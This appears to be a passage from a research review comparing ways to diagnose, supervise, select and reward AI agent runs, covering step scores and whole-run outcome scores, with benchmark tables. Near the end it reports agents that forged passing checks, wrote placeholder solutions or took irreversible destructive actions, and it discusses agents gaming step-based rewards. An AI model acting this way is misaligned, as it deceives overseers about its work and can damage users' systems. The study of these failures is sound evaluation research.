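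In 60% of the diagnoses, however, the model chose a step in the last quarter of the run. When models chose the final step voluntarily, 90% of the continuations succeeded, mostly because the run lacked only one action at the end. In those cases the diagnosing model was finishing the task for the agent, which takes competence at the task more than skill at finding an early mistake.

Repairs worked better on average when a diagnosis named the step most of the other models chose (+48.1 points, compared with +30.5 for other steps). However, how often a model agreed with the others was a poor predictor of how well it repaired. GPT-6 Astra named the consensus step most often, on 87% of the failures, but ranked eighth by causal repair.

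### Stepping in during the run

Canale and Soulis also tested whether a model could prevent the failure during a run. A supervising model watched the same 62 runs and 25 successful ones without being told which had succeeded. Before each irreversible action, it could let the agent proceed or replace the action, with at most one replacement per run. Each replacement carried a 5-point penalty.

Gemini 3.8 Flash scored best of the five supervisors, averaging +29.1 points over all 87 runs. The much smaller DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came second at +27.5, a difference too small to tell from these data which of the two is better. GPT-6.1 Sol came last at +18.1.

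Four supervisors had also diagnosed the 62 failures afterwards. The table compares the causal repair of the same model on the same runs, without the 5-point charge:

| Model | Diagnosing afterwards | Intervening during the run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | −14.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | −4.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | −1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +3.2 |

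Only GPT-6.1 Sol's difference was statistically significant (p = 0.002). The restriction to irreversible actions doesn't explain this difference, because 90% of the model's later diagnoses named a step where a live supervisor could also have acted. During the run, GPT-6.1 Sol intervened earlier than the other supervisors and mostly made the agent read something, such as an order or a policy. The agent still had to make the later decision itself and could repeat its mistake. Canale and Soulis caution that the gap may be specific to this model.

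False alarms hardly changed the success rate in this setting, although the supervisors interfered with between 1 and 8 of the 25 successful runs. An agent usually finishes after someone replaces one refund or e-mail, but it has to redo everything after a restart. Most of the successful runs came from a stronger agent than the failed ones, so a supervisor could have recognised the agent's style rather than its mistakes. Canale and Soulis added a few successes by the weaker agents and found no sign of this.

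### Why the results differ

The two preprints conflict less than they appear to, because they compare the marked action with different alternatives. The fall in value measures it against the agent's own average action from the same position, while causal repair measures it against the action that the diagnosing model supplies.

Suppose an agent reaches a point where it issues the wrong refund in 95% of attempts and then always fails. In the other 5% it issues the right refund and succeeds 90% of the time. Its chance of success before the refund is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, so the wrong refund lowers it by only 0.045, a drop that sampling 16 continuations would almost never reveal. If a model supplies the right refund instead, the chance of success is 0.90 rather than 0. A step where the success rate does not measurably fall can therefore still be an excellent place for a correction, provided that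 someone knows the correction.

The choice of tasks widens this difference. Shen and colleagues selected tasks that the agent sometimes solves, so a fresh attempt has a good chance of success and a mark is useful only if it does better. Canale and Soulis selected failures that the agent tends to repeat, so another attempt seldom helps and a supplied action can add the most. Canale and Soulis also told the diagnosing models that the run had failed, whereas the judges had to work that out. The decoy results suggest that the GPT-6 judges were worst at this part of the task.

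A wrong refund is a single action with a single right answer, whereas a coding agent usually goes wrong while reading files, when it settles on a wrong explanation of the bug. A replacement action can make the agent open the right file, but it can't remove the wrong explanation from the conversation. Nobody has measured causal repair on coding runs. OpsWorld is also a single simulated environment with small agents, and stronger models made the repairs. Its results are good evidence that the protocol works but weak evidence about agents in general.

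This suggests that developers shouldn't automatically restart a run when a judge marks a step as wrong, unless the judge rarely flags good runs. Once a run has failed its tests, a proposed correction at the marked step looks worth trying, at least for work made up of separate, checkable actions.

### The case for first-error labels

Rahman and colleagues list five uses for their labels: helping people debug a run, testing whether judges can find mistakes, training reward models, ranking finished attempts, and helping agents learn from failure. They never proposed the labels as a signal for restarts. Several of the five uses need a record of what the agent did wrong, which a fall in value doesn't provide. A developer who learns that the success rate fell sharply at a harmless file search still has to work out why, while a label on the edit where the agent ignored the test output gives the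 developer something to fix.

A label also stays valid when the agent changes, unlike a prefix value, and it costs far less than hundreds of continuations. Shen and colleagues paid about $53 in total for their judges to read the first agent's runs.

Their test also provides little evidence about the labels in Traverse itself, because they used judges with Traverse's prompt and one human reader, not Traverse's annotators. Judges that flag most successful runs are a poor stand-in for human labels. The test did not include Scout either.

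These results count against Rahman and colleagues' description of the first mistake as the decisive event, after which every later step inherits a corrupted state. In their own coding data, most runs with a marked mistake still solved the task, so the success rate should often barely change at the marked step, as Shen and colleagues found. Far fewer computer-use runs recovered, so marked mistakes there may coincide with real drops in the success rate much more often. Nobody has measured how the success rate changes from step to step in those runs.

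Neither preprint tested the retry that a first-error verifier is meant to support, in which the same agent restarts from just before the marked step, with or without a note about the mistake. Shen and colleagues have much of the data for the version without a note, because they ran continuations from just before each marked step. Comparing the success rates of those continuations with those of fresh attempts given the same number of steps would show whether returning to that point works better than starting over.

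## Step scoring compared with whole-run outcome scoring

Instead of returning to the step where an error was found, an agent can attempt the task several times, have a model give each finished run one score, and submit the highest-scoring run. This simpler method, called *best-of-N selection*, needs no checkpoints or step labels. Step scores and outcome scores are also alternatives for steering a run in progress, directing a retry and training an agent. In mathematics, the early comparison by Lightman and colleagues favoured step scores. For agents, the better choice depends on the use.

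### Telling a flawed run from a sound one

Every use except selection starts with a judgment that something is wrong. Rahman and colleagues tested how well judges do this on Traverse, treating any step number a judge returned as a verdict that the run contained a mistake. They scored the verdicts by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged runs that contain a mistake) with recall (the share of runs with a mistake that the judge flags). The best F1 was 69.9% in software engineering and 88.2% in computer use, but no judge located the first mistake in even a third of the flawed runs in either domain.

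That gap makes detection look easier than it was, because a rule that flagged every run would score 67.5% in software engineering, where 306 of the 600 runs contain a mistake, and 85.7% in computer use, where 541 of 721 do. Five of the six judges scored below this rule in software engineering, and two did in computer use. The best judge was far ahead of the rule only in the science runs, at 80.0% against 54.3%.

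The published precision and recall also imply how often each judge flagged a run without a marked mistake:

| Judge | Software, flawed runs flagged | Software, sound runs flagged | Computer use, flawed runs flagged | Computer use, sound runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 98% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 48% | 97% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 92% | 51% |

GPT-5.5 flags too much in both domains. Claude Opus 4.6 flags too little in software but flags half of the sound computer-use runs. These figures don't show how well the judges predict whether a run passes its tests, because many software runs pass despite a marked mistake.

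### Choosing among finished runs

Selection tolerates more scoring error than detection. A judge that scores every run too low can still choose well if it scores passing runs above failing runs of the same task.

To choose among finished runs, Rahman and colleagues compute the probability that Scout judges each one correct and keep the run with the highest probability. Although Scout was trained on step labels, here it serves as an outcome model. It doesn't pick out a step, and no agent returns to one, so the results don't test backtracking.

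On Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 tasks, five runs per task), the runs Scout chose succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing from the same runs, reached 84.3%, about five tasks fewer than Scout. On SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks, about three runs per task), Scout reached 78.0% and Gemini 3 Flash reached 77.4%, a difference of three tasks.

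Scout was trained mostly on terminal runs, and Rahman and colleagues don't state whether its training data included the selection tasks. If it did, Scout had an advantage over the Gemini models. The science benchmark BixBench avoids this problem because Scout's training data included no science runs. Selecting from 16 runs on BixBench raised success from 50.1% to 53.2%.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, used a general model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, without training it. An ordinary judge that grades runs from 1 to 5 often gives two runs the same grade. Kwok and colleagues instead read the probability that the model assigns to every grade and take the average:

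score = Σ (grade × probability of that grade).

If a judge model gives a run a 55% chance of a 5 and a 45% chance of a 4, an ordinary judge reports 5, while averaging the possible scores by probability gives 4.55. In one task, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its result. Over 100 repetitions, the ordinary judge tied the good run with the bad one 88 times and preferred the good one 12 times. The averaged score, on a 20-grade scale, preferred the good run 77 times and the bad one 23 times. If coin tosses had broken its ties, the ordinary judge would have chosen correctly about 56 times, so the averaged score helped, but by less than the gap between 12 and 77.

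The method takes 24 model calls per pair of runs, because the model compares each pair eight times on each of three criteria. Comparing every pair among five runs takes 240 calls, and the model reads two complete runs in each call. For larger sets of N runs, Kwok and colleagues compare each run with two random neighbours and then only with the k leaders, which takes N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. With 20 runs and three leaders, that is 74 comparisons instead of 190.

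Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained an outcome model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. It reads a whole coding run and answers YES or NO, and its score is the relative probability of YES. Its training labels came from running the tests. Using this score to choose among 32 runs per task raised one agent, Qwen3-Coder-Max, from 67.0% to 74.6% on SWE-bench Verified. Two methods that chose among the same agent's runs by running model-written tests reached 65.0% and 67.6%.

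Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, come closest to a controlled comparison of the two kinds of training. They built three scorers from the same 8-billion-parameter language model and used each to choose among five runs on nine kinds of task, including web shopping, household games and tool use. The first scorer learned the value of each intermediate state from a tree search that continues the agent's run from many points. The second learned only from the outcomes of 16 runs per task. The third was the language model used as a judge, with no training as a scorer.

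| Scorer | Learned from | Test | Runs per task | One attempt | Chosen run | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | Human step labels | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5 | 81.8% | 90.2% | not given |
| Scout | Human step labels | SWE-bench Verified | about 3 | 75.6% to 76.8% | 78.0% | not given |
| Kwok and colleagues | No training | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| Kwok and colleagues | No training | SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |
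| SWE-RM | Test results | SWE-bench Verified | 32 | 67.0% | 74.6% | not given |
| AgentRM | State values | Nine kinds of task | 5 | 52.7 | 61.5 | not given |
| AgentRM | Outcomes | Nine kinds of task | 5 | 52.7 | 54.7 | not given |
| AgentRM | No training | Nine kinds of task | 5 | 52.7 | 52.1 | not given |

The AgentRM rows give average scores that include partial credit. Step-level training scored higher, even though the scorers were used to choose whole runs. The tree search produced far more training data than the 16 runs per task, but a scorer trained on only about 4,000 states still reached 57.6. The value scorer and the outcome scorer also use different formulas, so the advantage may not come from the labels alone.

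A perfect selector would pick a passing run whenever one exists. On Terminal-Bench, Kwok and colleagues gained 3.4 of the 9.0 points that a perfect selector would add to a single attempt's score, or 38%. On SWE-bench, they gained 2.1 of 8.3, or 25%. Scout's Terminal-Bench result looks much better, but the two selectors may not have chosen from the same runs. Rahman and colleagues took their candidate runs from an earlier online release by Kwok and colleagues, and the two papers name different agents.

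### Using both scores to choose

In AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues asked five language models to label every step of eight runs per GAIA task and to predict each run's outcome. They then selected a run in four ways: the first run predicted to succeed, the run with the most steps labeled correct, the run with the highest share of steps labeled correct, and a run chosen by its step labels from among those predicted to succeed.

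| Model giving the labels | Outcome only | Two stages | Highest share | Most correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6% | 58.5% | 54.7% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 56.6% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 49.1% | 45.3% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 35.9% | 50.9% | 49.1% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 37.7% | 43.4% | 47.2% | 41.5% |

The two-stage rule beat the outcome prediction in every row, though by only one task out of 53 in two of them. Step labels alone beat outcomes alone only for the two weaker models. The outcome rule was also at a disadvantage because it used only the labels "success" and "failure" and took the first run with a predicted success, so any sensible way of breaking ties should have helped it. A graded outcome score like that of Kwok and colleagues might have helped as much as the step labels did, but Fan and colleagues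 didn't test one.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Larger*, use the two kinds of score at different stages. Their coding agent works in three phases: finding the relevant files, finding the faulty code and writing the fix. In each of the first two phases, the agent produces several candidate answers, and a process reward model selects the best few for the next phase. After the third, the system tests the fixes and keeps those that pass the most tests, and an outcome reward model breaks any ties. The process model scores the result of a whole phase rather than a single command, so it scores only two rounds of candidates per attempt.

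With a budget of eight, the system solved 46.0% of SWE-bench Verified, against 37.6% for the same 32-billion-parameter model without the search. That gain includes the effects of the tests and the outcome model. On a sample of 100 issues, Ma and colleagues compared the full system with tests alone, tests plus the outcome model, and a vote among the fixes. The full system did best at budgets of 2, 4 and 8, but the results appear only in a chart, and a lead of a few points on 100 issues could be chance. On the hardest issues, a larger budget slightly lowered the success rate.

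### Steering a run in progress

An outcome score normally arrives too late to change the run. Kwok and colleagues tried to get an earlier signal by applying their scorer to partial runs. They then measured the rank correlation between a step's position and its score, where 1 means the score rises at every step. The correlation averaged 0.848 on successful Terminal-Bench runs and 0.769 on failed ones.

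Kwok and colleagues interpret this as a calibrated measure of progress and an early warning. The evidence for an early warning is weak, because the scores also rose through most failed runs. However, a rank correlation ignores the level of the scores, and a failed run may score lower throughout. In one example, an agent filled the disk by installing an unnecessarily large package, and its scores stayed well below those of a successful run on the same task. Nobody has tested whether the scores fall at the step where the mistake occurs.

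Step scores can be used to choose an agent's actions during a run. Xia and colleagues used their value scorer for *beam search*, which keeps five partial runs, proposes five next actions for each and retains the best five of the 25. The average rose from 61.5 with best-of-5 selection to 63.3, but the agent had to write about five times as many actions, and results fell on four of the nine kinds of task. Beam search also needs five copies of the environment that can change independently, which is easy to arrange in a game but impossible in a customer's live account.

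Steering an agent by step scores can also make it worse if the labels are poor. SWE-Shepherd's rule-based step scores lowered the number of solved tasks in the small test described earlier, and restarting runs at the steps that judges marked made results slightly worse.

### Four attempts or one return

An outcome score can show only that a run needs a retry, while a step score can also show where the retry should begin.

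Suppose a full attempt takes 50 steps and succeeds half the time. One plan makes four attempts and has a model choose one. If some attempts pass and others fail, the model picks a passing one 80% of the time. The other plan makes one attempt and runs a detector that flags 80% of failed runs and 20% of successful ones. If the detector flags the run, the agent goes back once to just before step 21 and redoes the last 30 steps. For a failed run, this return point is early enough to undo the mistake 75% of the time, and the agent then succeeds 50% of the time. When the return point is too late, the agent succeeds 10% of the time, so it fixes 40% of flagged failures on average. If the flagged run was successful, the agent succeeds again 70% of the time.

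The four attempts all pass with probability 0.0625 and all fail with the same probability, so the first plan succeeds with probability 0.0625 + 0.875 × 0.8 = 0.76. The second succeeds with probability 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7) + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.63. The table also includes a third plan, which restarts a flagged run from the beginning, and repeats the calculation for tasks with reliable tests. With tests, the agent stops making full attempts after the first success, and no plan discards a good run.

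| Plan | Success | Average steps | Steps per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four attempts, model chooses | 76% | 200 | 262 |
| One attempt and one return, model detects | 63% | 65 | 103 |
| One attempt and one restart, model detects | 65% | 75 | 115 |
| Up to four attempts, tests decide | 94% | 94 | 100 |
| One attempt and one return, tests detect | 70% | 65 | 93 |
| One attempt and one restart, tests detect | 75% | 75 | 100 |

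Without tests, returning to an earlier step takes a third as many steps as making four full attempts, but the success rate is 13 points lower. Most of the saving comes from retrying only when a run looks bad, since a plain restart saves nearly as many steps. Returning to the right step saves another 12 steps per success. With tests, full attempts take almost the same number of steps per success as returning, and they reach a much higher success rate because the agent can keep trying.

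The location matters more if the mistake comes late. If the agent could return to step 41 and repeat only ten steps, and the chances stayed the same, the second plan would take 55 steps, or 87 per success. The four attempts finish sooner because they can run at the same time, while a return has to wait for the first attempt to finish.

These calculations treat attempts as independent, which overstates the benefit of repeated sampling. Kwok and colleagues' agent passed 83.1% of the time on Terminal-Bench. If every task had that pass rate, at least one of five attempts would succeed on 99.99% of tasks. The actual figure was 92.1%, because the agent fails some tasks nearly every time. Neither plan helps much on those tasks unless the agent has new information when it retries.

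### Training an agent

A score used as a training reward has to be accurate for many runs, not only the best one. Shum and colleagues used two early versions of their outcome model to choose among runs, which raised success by 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training an agent on the first version gave steady improvement, but training on the second became unstable and collapsed.

The two models differed on AUC and calibration, which best-of-N selection does not measure. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, including runs on different tasks. The first model's AUC was higher by 0.095. Calibration is how closely scores match success rates, so runs scored 0.9 should succeed about 90% of the time. The first model's calibration error was about a third of the second's. A verifier's success at best-of-N selection, including Scout's, is therefore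 poor evidence that it would make a good reward.

Shum and colleagues then trained agents with a reward that adds the model's score s, between 0 and 1, to the test result:

r = 1 + s if the tests pass, s if they fail, and −0.5 + s if the run is unfinished.

When the reward combines test results with the process reward model's score, a passing run always gets at least as much reward as a failing one, and the score ranks runs with the same test result. The agent trained this way solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt per task, against 51.8% with tests alone. Training on the model's score alone gave faster early progress but a weaker final agent. On Terminal Bench, the agent trained with a poorly calibrated model scored 15.0, against 30.0 for the agent trained on tests alone.

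Whole-run outcome rewards don't depend on which step went wrong. Step rewards should in principle help more in long runs, because they score each of the agent's decisions separately instead of crediting or blaming all of them together. There is little direct evidence for agents. Liang and colleagues' search for irrecoverable steps added about two points on competition mathematics with tools. Kwok and colleagues added prefix scores to the reward for a simulated robot arm. The arm reached the same success rate in 1.8 times fewer practice steps, and its final success rate was 0.76 instead of 0.69. In mathematics, rewarding the quality of whole solutions saved only about 10% of the training steps.

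The robot's reward at each step included the current progress score. A coding agent given that score as a reward at every step could earn more by staying at 0.8 than by finishing quickly. Rewarding the change in the score avoids this, because the changes add up to the final score minus the first, however many steps the agent takes.

### Arguments for each side

The main argument for outcome scores is that a test suite can label a run without anyone reading it. But an outcome model may need many runs to train on. Shum and colleagues found that models trained on fewer than 5,000 runs could choose worse as the number of candidates grew, and that the gains levelled off at about 25,000 runs. Scout's training set had 1,904 runs with human labels on every step. The two scorers were used on different candidates, so nobody knows which training set gives more accuracy.

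Tests can also be wrong. Shum and colleagues point out that tests taken from real repositories are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the reported issue. An outcome model trained on the results of these tests can average out random errors but will learn consistent ones. Ma and colleagues label the early phases of a run using the fix that the project's developers eventually merged. An agent's choice of files counts as correct if it matches the files the developers changed. This method doesn't require anyone to read or re-run the agent's work, but it counts a valid fix in a different file as a mistake.

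Supporters of step scores reply that some tasks allow only one attempt. Kwok and colleagues improved an agent's results on medical tasks from 70.2% to 73.3% by choosing among five runs, which was possible because the patient records were simulated. In a working hospital, every attempt could leave orders in a real patient's file. Running the agent on a copy of the system, or holding back its outside actions, would allow several attempts for some of this work. For the rest, the scorer has to judge each action before the agent takes it. Xia and colleagues found that this lowers accuracy only slightly, at least in simulated environments. Their scorer reached 61.5 when it judged the last action without its output, and 62.0 with the output.

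Another argument for step scores is that a passing run can include harmful actions. Rahman and colleagues counted between 3 and 14 solved runs, depending on the judge, that had taken an irreversible, destructive action. They also found agents that wrote placeholder solutions or forged a passing check. Best-of-N selection by test result would still submit such a run. But labelling steps for correctness also misses much of the harm, since more than half of the unsafe actions occurred in steps labelled correct. A search for suspicious commands missed 77% of the unsafe actions. Catching them requires a separate safety judgment, which a model could make about single steps or about the whole run.

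Critics of step scores worry that an agent could earn them without doing the task. The selection results of Fan and colleagues show two ways this might happen. For all five models, choosing the run with the most correct steps did worse than choosing the run with the highest share of correct steps, presumably because long runs collect more correct steps whether or not they succeed. Choosing by share, however, favours runs that stop early. The smallest agent in AgentProcessBench, Qwen3-4B, solved the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it often gave up before it could make further mistakes. An agent can also earn outcome scores without doing the task, as the forged checks show, but a sound hidden test is harder to satisfy by accident than a rule about steps.

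A step score can also penalize exploration, and an agent trained on it might stop exploring. Fan and colleagues found that models struggled more with neutral steps than with clearly right or wrong ones, and often labelled them correct. In that benchmark, unproductive exploration was therefore more likely to get undeserved credit than a penalty. An agent trained on such labels would have little reason to avoid dead ends and some reason to add harmless steps.
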